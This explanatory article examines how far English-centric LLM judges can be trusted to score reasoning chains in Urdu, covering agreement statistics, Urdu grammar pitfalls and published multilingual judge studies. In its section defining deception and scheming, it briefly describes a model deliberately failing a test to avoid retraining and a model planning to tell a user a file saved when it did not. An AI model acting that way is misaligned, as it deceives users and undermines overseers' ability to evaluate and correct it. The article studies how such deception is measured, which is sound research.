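# How far English-centric LLM judges can be trusted to score reasoning in low-resource languages

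## What an LLM judge does and what would make its scores valid

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt or train to score, label or rank text from another system. Researchers use judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because much of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. Many models write out their reasoning in intermediate steps before they answer, and a judge can grade those steps for soundness or honesty. Most judges are English-centric, which means their developers built, instructed and checked them mainly in English, even where the underlying model can process dozens of other languages. Researchers nonetheless apply them to Urdu, Yoruba and other languages with little training text, often with no fluent reader to check their judgments.

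### From one Urdu text to a percentage

In an invented example, a research team gives a model 1,000 questions in Urdu and saves each chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes before its answer. For a question about dividing an inheritance, the model states a rule and works through the shares, but its last line gives an answer that the working does not support. Nobody on the team reads Urdu, so the team sends the chain to an LLM judge with an English rubric for scoring how deceptive the reasoning is, from 1 (open and honest) to 10 (written to mislead). The judge gives it a 7. The team has decided to count any score of 7 or higher as deceptive, and 180 of the 1,000 chains score that high. The team reports that the model reasons deceptively in 18% of Urdu cases, compared with 9% for the same questions in English.

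Several conditions must hold for that 18% to measure what it appears to measure. The Urdu questions have to ask the same thing as the English ones, because a clumsy translation leads to muddled reasoning, which can look like evasion. The judge has to understand the Urdu, including the cues that a writer is quoting, doubting or conceding a point. Terms in the English rubric, such as "mislead", also have to refer to the same conduct in Urdu prose as in the English samples the rubric's author had in mind.

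A score of 7 must also mean the same thing for an Urdu chain as for an English one. If the judge gives unfamiliar text one extra point, every chain that deserved a 6 reaches 7 and is counted as deceptive. The threshold matters just as much. Lowering it catches more deceptive chains but also flags more innocent ones, and tuning it on English samples does not validate it for Urdu. Using the number of flags to estimate how many chains are deceptive assumes that the judge's false alarms and misses roughly cancel. The headline claim also assumes that the judge detected deception in the inheritance chain rather than a mistake.

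That case uses pointwise judging, in which the judge scores a single text. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two texts. A pairwise judge needs no fixed scale, because adding a point to every Urdu text would not change the order of two Urdu chains. But an ordering cannot show what percentage of chains are deceptive. To report that 18% are, someone has to set a threshold on an absolute scale or ask the judge for a yes or no, in which case the judge applies a threshold of its own that nobody can inspect.

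### Unfaithful, deceptive, scheming

It is easy to slide between these words, and a rubric that slides between them produces a number nobody can interpret.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a causal property. If a model produces a memorised answer and writes a derivation to fit it, the derivation is unfaithful, even though there is no intent to deceive. A person who has known a capital city since childhood might likewise make up a reason for knowing it when pressed.

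A system deceives when it produces an output because that output tends to cause a false belief in someone. What "because" requires in a machine is debatable, but without some such condition every mistake would count as a lie. Scheming is narrower. A model schemes when it pursues a goal that its developers or users would not endorse and conceals the pursuit, for instance by deliberately failing a test to avoid retraining. One odd chain of reasoning is not enough to establish scheming; the evidence would have to be a pattern of conduct, preferably one that changes with what the model stands to gain.

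A chain can also be faithful when the answer is deceptive. Suppose a model writes in its chain that a file did not save and that it will tell the user it did, and then does so. The inheritance chain from the invented case is nearly the reverse. Its last line does not follow from the working, so the answer may have come from something else, perhaps a memorised figure or an arithmetic slip, and nothing in the chain suggests that the model aimed to deceive.

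An LLM judge has only the text, so it can assess whether a reasoning chain appears to support the answer but not whether the model used the chain, as Resck and colleagues point out. To test whether the model used it, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions the hint, or they cut or corrupt the chain and check whether the answer changes.

### Validity, consistency and agreement

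A score is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures, in the language they use it in. The same judge with the same prompt can give valid scores for English and invalid ones for Urdu. Consistency is a weaker property. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same content, such as an Urdu reasoning chain and its English translation. A judge that flags every chain is perfectly consistent, but its scores aren't valid. Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and its value as evidence of validity depends on who the second rater is.

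Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) encountered the first of these differences early, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that gave the practice its name. They showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised that to 77.5%, but they left the examples out of their main runs, partly because of cost and partly because more consistency might not bring more accuracy.

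One model is also a poor check on another, because models that share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. In their data on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 in 94% of non-tied cases and with Claude in 95%, but with the human voters in 87%.

The check that bears on validity in Urdu is a native reader, a fluent first-language reader who scores the original text with the same rubric as the judge. Say the invented team hires one and gives her 200 of the chains. Her verdicts and the judge's fall into a two-by-two table:

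| | Reader: deceptive | Reader: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the chain | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Judge does not flag it | 6 | 158 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of chains that are true cases, here 20 of 200, or 10%, if the reader is right. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge does not flag, here 158 of 180, or about 88%.

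The judge's labels match the reader's on 172 of 200 chains, or 86%. But the judge flags 18% of the chains as deceptive where she finds 10%, and 22 of its 36 flags are false alarms. Because there are nine honest chains for every deceptive one, a false-alarm rate of 12% is enough to produce more false alarms than correct flags. If English readers also found deception in 10% of the English chains, the reported gap between the languages would come entirely from the judge.

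Raw agreement hides all this, and a judge that never flagged anything would do even better on it, at 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the table pₒ is 0.86. The judge flags 18% of chains and the reader flags 10%, so by chance both would flag 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018 of them and both would pass 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.738, which makes pₑ 0.756. Kappa is then 0.104 / 0.244, or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The judge that never flags anything scores 0. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters and calculating chance agreement from how often the raters as a group use each label.

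Kappa also has the weakness that it changes with prevalence, the share of chains that are deceptive. If half the chains were deceptive, kappa would rise from 0.43 to 0.58 even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Sensitivity and specificity in the language concerned are therefore more useful for estimating how far off a reported rate is.

The native reader also has only the text, so her agreement would show that the judge scores Urdu chains roughly as a competent person does. It would not show whether the model was deceiving anyone. It helps to hire a second reader. If the two readers reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a judge at 0.43 looks fairly good by comparison, and the readers' low agreement suggests that the rubric is poor.

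### The figure of 80%

LLM judging came into wide use in 2023, and much of its reputation comes from Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as humans agreed with each other. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-turn questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched the human vote 85% of the time and humans matched each other 81% of the time. Including ties and verdicts that flipped when the order of the answers changed lowers these figures to 66% and 63%.

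Random voting would give 50% agreement in the version without ties and 33% in the version with them. Correcting for those chance rates gives GPT-4 a kappa with humans of about 0.70 and 0.49, respectively, which is still as good as the agreement between humans. But the better-known 85% figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, so it leaves out roughly a third of them, presumably the closer calls.

This was a careful study of English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual judging, notes this focus on English and finds that later work has sometimes relied on English evidence without repeating the check in the language being evaluated.

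That result differs from the invented Urdu case in more than language. The human labellers voted on pairs of answers, and the team converted GPT-4's pointwise scores into pairwise preferences before testing them. The 85% therefore does not show that a person would give a 7 to an answer the judge scores 7, even in English. The votes also concerned helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues set honesty aside and expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to it. That may well be true, but they did not test it.

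Their evidence on reasoning was discouraging. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. In one of their examples, the wrong working misled it even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. Showing it a reference solution cut the failures to 3, but a rubric for deception has no reference solution to show.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and researchers have since trained models specifically as judges. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, from JudgeLM and PandaLM in 2023 to M-Prometheus, a multilingual suite, in 2025. Training on many languages should help a judge read them, but the two-by-two table still has to be made for each language.

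### What "low-resource" means, and where Urdu falls

A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training models. The usual cut-off for "little" comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes using two counts. The number of Wikipedia pages stands in for raw text, and the number of entries in two large catalogues of language data stands in for labelled datasets.

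| Class | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text or labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
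| 4 | Much text, a fair amount of labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Urdu as an example of class 3 and Hindi, its close relative, as an example of class 4. The survey of 33 papers counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, but it also tries a stricter cut-off that excludes class 3, on the grounds that language models already support those languages fairly well. Urdu is low-resource only under the first definition, so whether a claim about "low-resource languages" includes it depends on the study.

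Counts of text are less ambiguous. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of cleaned web text, holds 2.7 billion words of Urdu, against 11.2 billion of Hindi, 39.7 billion of Persian and 588.6 billion of Russian. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes another collection, measured in tokens, the word pieces that models process. English has 2,847 billion tokens, 45% of the total. The published table lists every language with a share above 0.05%, including Albanian and Azerbaijani. Urdu is not listed, so it has at most about 3.2 billion tokens, roughly 1/900 of the English count. For Yoruba, the resource level that Resck and colleagues compute from the same collection works out at roughly 43,000 tokens, less than a short novel.

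None of this follows from the number of speakers. Urdu has about 246 million speakers, about 78 million of them first-language speakers. Danish has around six million speakers but ten times as much text in *FineWeb2* as Urdu. Joshi and colleagues open with a similar comparison between two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has 2 million Wikipedia articles and the other has 5,500.

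The amount of training text in a language depends on how much people write in it publicly, on pages that a crawler reaches and a filter keeps. About two thirds of Urdu's speakers learned it as a second language, and in Pakistan it shares official status with English, so much formal writing is presumably in English instead. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that Urdu accounts for 0.83% of all web pages but only 0.20% of pages on the most visited sites. English accounts for 20% of all web pages, about 24 times Urdu's share, yet the gap in the training text is 900 times. Either the estimate for Urdu is too high or much of the Urdu on the web never reaches the dataset, and these figures alone are not enough to tell which.

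The 2020 classes are also becoming outdated, at least for labelled data. *UrduMMLU* (2026) contains 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu, many of them on Urdu literature, Islamic studies and Pakistan studies. *UrduBench* (2026) translates well-known tests of mathematics and common sense into Urdu, and evaluates models on part of the set with chain-of-thought prompts. Both make it much easier to find out whether a model answers Urdu questions correctly. However, they provide answer keys, while the invented team needed a few hundred Urdu reasoning chains that fluent readers had marked as honest or deceptive.

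## What a judge must understand to read reasoning in Urdu

To score the inheritance chain from the invented example, a judge has to divide Urdu script into words, work out the grammar of each sentence and keep track of who did what. It also has to recognize when the writer is guessing, denying something, joking, being polite or repeating someone else's claim. Then it has to apply the English rubric to the Urdu reasoning. A mistake at any step can change the score, and the judge will still return a score after making one.

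The competence gap is the difference between a judge's accuracy in English and its accuracy in another language on the same task. Measuring it for Urdu requires matching English and Urdu texts with correct labels for both. Each of the Urdu studies provides only part of this. Some compare the two languages but test how well a model answers questions rather than how well it judges. Others test judging but lack either an English comparison or correct labels.

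### Script, spelling and tokens

Urdu is written from right to left in a script based on the Perso-Arabic alphabet, usually in a calligraphic style called Nastaliq. Writers normally leave out short vowels, so the same three letters, کیا, can spell *kyā* ("what") or *kiyā* ("did"). Spaces mark word boundaries less reliably than in English, because some letters never join to the next one and a writer can drop the space after them without much changing how the line looks. A fluent reader resolves these ambiguities from context without noticing.

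Before a language model reads Urdu text, a tokenizer groups the text's character codes into tokens. Tokenizers build their vocabulary from sequences that are common in the training text, so a language with a tiny share of that text tends to get few whole words and many fragments. The judge therefore has to read Urdu words in smaller pieces than English words. Some letters also look alike on screen but have separate Arabic and Urdu codes, so the same word can reach the model in two spellings. *UrduMMLU* converts these letters to a single form before testing any model, a step that a team scoring raw model output may overlook.

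Many people type Urdu in Latin letters instead. Roman Urdu has no standard spelling, and even the word for "not" is spelled *nahi*, *nahin* and *nai*. Still, there is some evidence that models do better on it than on Urdu script. In *U-MIRAGE*, Faheem, Ullah and colleagues (2026) gave six models medical questions in English, Urdu script and Roman Urdu, and the models consistently scored higher on Roman Urdu than on Urdu script. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) found that models' labels for social media posts changed least under translation into English when the original was in Roman Urdu, or in Roman Urdu mixed with English. They suggest that shared vocabulary and tokens may explain this. However, they had only one dataset of each kind, and for one of the two they converted emotion labels into hate speech labels.

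Mixing languages like this, known as code-switching, is common in Pakistan. In an example from the same study, someone asks in Urdu whether a colleague attended today's meeting, using the English words "meeting" and "attend", and then adds in English, "Or should we reschedule?" Reasoning chains in Urdu script probably contain plenty of English too, especially technical terms. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found no hate-speech dataset that mixes English with Urdu script, so they could not measure how well models screen such text.

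### How a candid sentence can look evasive

Three short sentences illustrate how grammar alone could mislead a judge, although no one has observed a judge making these mistakes.

| Urdu | Transliteration | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| انہوں نے میدان مار لیا | *unhoṅ ne maidān mār liyā* | they · (subject marker) · field · strike · took | They won, or he won, or she won |
| جہاں سے بھی گزرو گے خوش رہو گے | *jahāṅ se bhī guzro ge khush raho ge* | where · from · ever · pass-you · will · happy · stay-you · will | Wherever you go, you will be happy |
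| فائل محفوظ ہو گئی ہو گی | *fāil mahfūz ho gaī ho gī* | file · safe · become · went · be · will | The file has presumably saved |

*UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) gives the sentence about winning as an example of a claim too ambiguous to check. *Unhoṅ* is plural in form, but Urdu speakers also use it for one person they respect, man or woman. The verb doesn't show who is meant, because in this construction it agrees with the field and not with the winner. If the inheritance chain refers to the dead man as *unhoṅ* out of respect, a judge that reads the word as "they" will attribute decisions about the estate to an unnamed group, and may mark the writer down for hiding who was responsible.

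The sentence about being happy appears in *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Arif, Azeemi and colleagues, 2024) as an example of harmless text, with an extra *se* that is removed here. Neither half contains a word for "you", but the verb endings show that the subject is *tum*, the familiar "you". With the polite *āp*, the endings would be *-eṅ ge*, which Urdu also uses for "we" and "they". A reasoning chain might include *pehle qarz adā kareṅ ge*, "first [we] will pay off the debts", as its next step. If a judge supplies "they" instead, the writer seems to be passing the job to somebody else.

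The sentence about the file is an invented example. *Ho gī* is a future form of "to be", but after a completed action it usually marks an inference, so the writer believes the file saved but has not checked. A judge that misses this will read the sentence as a flat statement that the file saved and, if the file did not save, will mistake an honest guess for a lie.

Reported speech can cause the same trouble. Urdu often keeps the original speaker's pronoun, so a sentence that translates word for word as "he said that I took the money" may well mean that he admitted taking it.

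A strong current model would probably read any of these correctly in isolation, but older models had trouble with such words. When Arif and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the part of speech of marked words in Urdu sentences, it did poorly on pronouns and auxiliary verbs, the classes to which *unhoṅ* and *ho gī* belong. Its best macro-F1 was 54.6 out of 100, while a small model they had trained for the task reached 67.6. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight and penalises both misses and false alarms. On sarcasm in Urdu tweets, GPT-4-Turbo scored at most 69.2, against 84.4 for a specialised model. These results are two years old, and naming a word's part of speech is not the same as understanding it, so they are better evidence of where to look for errors than of how many remain.

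### Urdu that began as English

Much of the Urdu in tests of language models was translated from English. *UrduBench* describes a translation error in a question about what the sun is responsible for. When a system translated the options separately from the question, the option "children growing up and getting old" became a full sentence, "children are growing up and getting old", which cannot complete the question. Translating the question and options together, with human checking, made the option fit the question again.

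The bad translation of that option is readable Urdu, but it fits the question poorly. This is a particular problem for a judge of reasoning, which must decide whether one line follows from another and may penalise the writer for a break in the logic that the translator introduced. Translation also damages idioms. Under the guidelines for the training data behind *Alif* (2025), an Urdu language model, reviewers should replace literal translations of idioms with natural Urdu expressions and remove stray foreign characters.

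Some evidence suggests that translated questions are harder for models, although the comparison is loose. *UrduMMLU* compares its own questions, which mostly come from Urdu exams and websites, with translated questions from another benchmark in the same nine subjects. Five models scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher on *UrduMMLU*'s own questions. But the two sets contain different questions, and the translated ones are much longer, with a median of 112 characters against 39, so they may be harder for reasons other than translation.

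### How well models answer questions in Urdu

In the most direct comparison of the two languages, Faheem and colleagues found that models scored 6% to 10% lower on the Urdu versions of medical questions than on the English ones. Medical facts do not depend on language, so the drop presumably reflects trouble reading Urdu or recalling in Urdu what the model learned in English. Some small compressed models fell to near-random accuracy. Asking models to reason step by step improved the small ones by 8% to 20% but made the larger ones up to 3% worse, which hints that the larger models did not reach their right answers through their written reasoning.

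*UrduBench* tested 23 open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. The best, Gemma-3-12B, averaged 59.4% over four sets of questions. It solved 80.8% of the primary-school maths problems when prompted to reason step by step, but answered only 49.4% of the common-sense questions correctly. The gap was wider for Gemma-2-9B, which scored 73.6% on the maths and 25.3% on common sense, where guessing would give 20%. A model that can follow a word problem in Urdu should not do so badly on everyday questions, so the method of scoring the answers may partly explain the gap. The study reports no English results for comparison and leaves out the strongest commercial models.

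*UrduMMLU*, from June 2026, has much newer models. These are some of its results with instructions in Urdu:

| Model | Science, technology and maths | Humanities | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 72.9% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.4% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 37.7% | 43.9% |
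| Alif 8B | 29.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% |

These figures set an upper limit on the competence gap between English and Urdu, but they can't measure it directly because the questions have no English version. Gemini 3.5 Flash answers 97.8% of the science and maths questions correctly in Urdu, so it could do at most 2.2 points better on the same questions in English. For school science, the gap has nearly closed in the best models. Small open models, which a research team with little money might run as judges, remain far behind.

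The humanities column is harder to interpret. It covers subjects such as Urdu literature and language and Islamic studies, for which an English version would hardly make sense. The lower scores could come from missing knowledge, harder questions or faulty answer keys, and *UrduMMLU* acknowledges that it cannot separate these. Alif's result is a reason not to choose a judge just because it was trained for Urdu. Alif trails the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B by 15 points, partly because it tends to give answers in an unreadable format.

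Switching the instructions from Urdu to English changed scores by less than a point for most models that reliably followed the answer format. This is mildly reassuring for anyone using an English rubric, but an instruction to choose one of four options is much harder to misunderstand than a rubric's description of what counts as misleading.

### How well models label Urdu text

Labelling someone else's text is closer to a judge's job. Kara-Isitt and colleagues had five models label about 4,400 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model labelled the original post, translated it into English and labelled its own translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the translation a different label in 15.9% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.3% and GPT-4o in 18.0%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 27.3% and 31.6%.

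The study emphasizes most the posts that a model labeled normal in the original but flagged in English. These range from 2.4% of posts for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen, and they make up less than a third of each model's changed labels. In the other changes, the model gave the original a harsher label or switched between hateful and offensive. This is better evidence that labels are unstable than that models are too lenient in Urdu.

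Kara-Isitt and colleagues argue that comprehension is not the problem, since the model can recognise the harm once it has translated the post. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model that needs the extra step of translation to work out what the post means has not read the original as well as it could. The translator also matters. In a recheck of 125 posts with three of the models, 12.0% to 15.2% of labels changed with Google Translate, compared with 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB-200, an open translation model. An English control dataset showed no changes because there was nothing to translate, so it is still unknown how often the same models would change their labels between two wordings of an English post.

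*Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) adapts three English benchmarks into Urdu with the help of native speakers. One part uses Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier trained mainly on English, to label 12,584 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. It flagged 74.12% of the English pairs and 88.74% of the Urdu ones as unsafe. Hashmat and colleagues attribute the rise to "genuine model behavior", but no model wrote new answers for the Urdu test. The answers came from the existing English dataset, and most of them had only been translated and edited.

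On 300 Urdu inputs and the matching English pairs, the classifier agreed with human labels 92% of the time in English and 88% in Urdu, a gap the paper treats as marginal. If that sample was typical, though, people could have judged from 66% to 82% of the English pairs unsafe and from 77% to 100% of the Urdu ones. Those ranges overlap, so the pairs might be equally unsafe in both languages. Raw machine translation raised the flag rate further, to 93.06%, which is hard to explain if local Pakistani content made the Urdu pairs unsafe.

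On honesty, *Pak3H* also reports that GPT-4o-mini's combined score for truthful and informative answers drops from 70.21% in English to 50.62% in Urdu. However, the paper describes GPT-4o-mini as a model under test in some places and as a judge in others, so it is unclear whether its answers or its judging got worse.

Fact-checking is another form of judging, and *UrduFactCheck* has correct labels to compare with the model's verdicts. It uses a language model to search the web for evidence and decide whether an Urdu claim is true. On 631 claims, of which 25% were false, GPT-4.1 caught 85% of the false claims but accepted only 56% of the true ones, so it labeled 54% of all the claims false, more than twice the correct share.

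Ahmad and colleagues then used a version of the system based on GPT-4o-mini to grade answers from twelve other models. It accepted only about 46% of the claims from even the best of these models as true. In the earlier tests, that version had accepted 55% to 58% of true claims. If it was equally strict with the new answers, a model that made only true claims would have scored below 60%.

Poor reading of Urdu is only one possible cause of the errors. The study examined 180 of them and attributed 59 to missing or inaccurate evidence, 49 to faulty reasoning and 31 to wrong or outdated knowledge in the model. It also counted partly supported claims as true, which a strict checker might reasonably reject. The study had no English run for comparison, so some of this harshness may have nothing to do with Urdu.

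### Answering well and judging well

High accuracy on *UrduMMLU* does not establish that a model can score reasoning, though a model near the bottom of the table would certainly be a poor choice of judge. The questions average between 41 and 49 characters, about one short line, and the correct answer is always among the options. A model can often choose it by recognising a few nouns and numbers. It may never need to notice a hedge, and no answer depends on how candid a writer is.

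A judge that can solve a problem may still be misled by someone else's wrong solution, as GPT-4 was in the English maths trials of Zheng and colleagues. A judge's own exam score also would not show whether it draws the line between a 6 and a 7 where a native reader would.

A sensible explanation from the judge is not enough to show that its verdict is right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences in seven languages, including Urdu. The judges could write explanations that supported their verdicts even when people disagreed.

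Good judging in Urdu is also weak evidence that a model can answer Urdu questions. A judge can see that the last line of the inheritance chain contradicts the working without knowing any inheritance law, and given a reference answer, it can grade a physics solution it could not have produced. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 72.9% in the humanities may reflect its knowledge of Urdu poetry and religious studies more than its ability to read *ho gī* in a maths problem.

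## How often judges agree with native readers

The team in the invented example hired one Urdu reader and compared her verdicts on 200 reasoning chains with the judge's. Published comparisons like this are the most direct evidence of whether a judge can be trusted outside English, but they are patchy. Recent judges agree well with native readers on some labels in some languages and poorly on others, and the amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict how well they agree.

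### Who checks, and in which languages

The best count of multilingual research on LLM judges comes from the 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The survey searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as of November 2025. It found 650 papers on LLM judges, of which only 49 also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". Of those 49, 33 used a language model to evaluate output. Most of the other 16 used models to label raw data or studied something else.

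Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human verdicts or existing correct labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge agreed with itself, and eight did not check the judge. Three of those eight used judges on low-resource languages. Duwal and colleagues had GPT-4o score Nepali, and Okewunmi and colleagues had three models score Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o across 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated its preferences as the correct answers. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and ten of those used no other judge. Only one of the 33 papers lists Urdu.

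The survey's main finding is that some judges used in other languages have been checked against human ratings only in English. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge that rates whether dialogue is coherent in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. They compared it with human ratings only in English, where a rated benchmark already existed. A reader who sees "validated against human ratings" next to results in five languages will assume the validation covered all five. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated the test questions of Zheng and colleagues into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's rate of agreement with human raters from the English study.

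That criticism is fair to these papers, but the survey's own paper-by-paper listing doesn't support its conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English only. Of the 23 papers that checked their judge, 15 did so in every language they used, three in some of their languages, and two only in English, while three didn't specify. Of the 19 papers with at least one low-resource language, ten checked the judge in all their languages, which is a mediocre record. The true rate may be lower, because a search of titles and abstracts misses papers that mention their judge only in the methods section, and those papers probably check less.

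### GPT-4 against native speakers

The early measurements all concern GPT-4. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings of about 7,300 texts in nine languages with ratings from three people per text. The texts all came from an application that runs on GPT-4. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority, measured by weighted F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 in English, 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese. Agreement among the people was 0.98, 0.89 and 0.91 in the same languages.

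GPT-4 mostly erred by scoring too high. On the criteria with a scale from 0 to 2, it gave a 2 in most cases, including many where people disagreed or gave less. For Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, people disagreed on 26% of the cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave any of those a 0 or a 1. Hada and colleagues also shuffled a tenth of the words in each text. For Chinese and Japanese texts written from a short prompt, GPT-4 did not lower its rating of how natural the language sounded. Hada and colleagues suggest that flexible word order might explain this, but random shuffling should still bother a fluent reader. GPT-4 did return the same score and justification five times out of five.

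People rated most of these texts as good, so a judge that gave everything a 2 would have matched them most of the time. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement came from this. Their least-resourced language was Czech, a class 4 language, so the study includes no low-resource language by the usual cut-off.

*METAL* (2024), by some of the same researchers, dealt with both problems. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 summaries of deliberately varied quality in ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili, and asked native speakers to rate them. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 matched the native speakers' ratings more closely than GPT-3.5-Turbo or Google's PaLM 2 did, although GPT-3.5-Turbo came closest on some criteria in Bengali. The models often gave incorrect reasons for their scores.

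The largest early study is by Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages, half of them about local culture, and 30 models answered them. Workers recruited across India made about 90,000 judgments, three for each item, and GPT-4 judged the same items. These are the kappas:

| | Readers with each other | GPT-4 with readers |
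|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers (pairwise) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise, cultural questions only | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer (pointwise) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Pointwise, cultural questions only | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4's judgments were close to the readers' when it compared two answers (pairwise judging), but much less so when it scored each answer alone (pointwise judging), as the hypothetical Urdu team did. It gave higher scores than the readers did and often missed made-up facts. When the readers thought both answers contained made-up facts, GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for the readers.

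Pointwise agreement was weakest in Bengali and Odia, and pairwise agreement was weakest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain how well GPT-4 judged it. Bengali was among the weakest on both measures, even though it is in class 3 with Urdu and has more text than the class 1 languages Odia, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu. A team therefore can't assume that a judge is reliable in Urdu because it did well in a language with less text.

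### How a ranking can be right when the verdicts are wrong

Watts and colleagues also ranked the models twice, once from the readers' verdicts and once from GPT-4's, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The pairwise rankings had an average tau of 0.76, so about 88% of the pairs were in the same order. The rankings from pointwise scores had an average tau of 0.65, and only 0.43 in Bengali.

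The most striking case is Marathi, where GPT-4 agreed very little with readers about which of two answers was better, yet the pairwise rankings had a tau of 0.82, above the average for the ten languages.

A judge can get many individual verdicts wrong and still rank models much as readers do, because a ranking averages over many verdicts. In Marathi, each of the 12 models was compared with the other 11 on 20 questions, which gives 220 comparisons per model. Suppose readers prefer model A to model B on 60% of questions, and a judge picks the readers' choice only 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. The judge will then choose A on 54% of questions (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 8, but with 1,000 questions A would still almost always come out ahead. Rankings are also easier to get right when the models differ a lot, as they did here, from GPT-4o at the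 top to Llama-2 7B near the bottom.

In machine translation, language models are also better at ranking systems than at scoring single segments of text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking translation systems at WMT25, the field's main yearly competition. On single segments, simpler metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better than the language models. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) ran a related task across 30 languages. According to the survey, some judges' rankings of systems for open-ended writing correlated very highly with human rankings, but their scores for single answers correlated only moderately. The survey also cites Lu and colleagues (2025), whose judges agreed with human ratings 83% to 88% of the time on which of two translation systems was better,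 and about 51% to 55% of the time on single segments.

Averaging does not help in this way with a deception rate, because the rate is a count of single verdicts. The judge in the invented Urdu table caught 70% of deceptive chains and wrongly flagged about 12% of honest ones. If it scored two models whose true deception rates were 10% and 5%, it would report 18% and 15%. The models would be in the right order, but both rates would be far too high, and the first would no longer be close to twice the second. Scoring 100,000 chains would make these figures more precise without correcting them, since the number of false alarms grows with the sample.

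Even the judge's ranking can be trusted only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for everything it ranks. That assumption is reasonable for two similar models writing in Urdu, but much less so for one model writing in both Urdu and English, which is the comparison behind the invented team's headline.

### Newer judges do better, with exceptions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human ones on a 5% sample and found kappas of 0.69 in Hindi, 0.67 in Bengali and 0.64 in Tamil. Agreement also varied with the content, with a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for prompts the researchers had classed as tricky or ambiguous.

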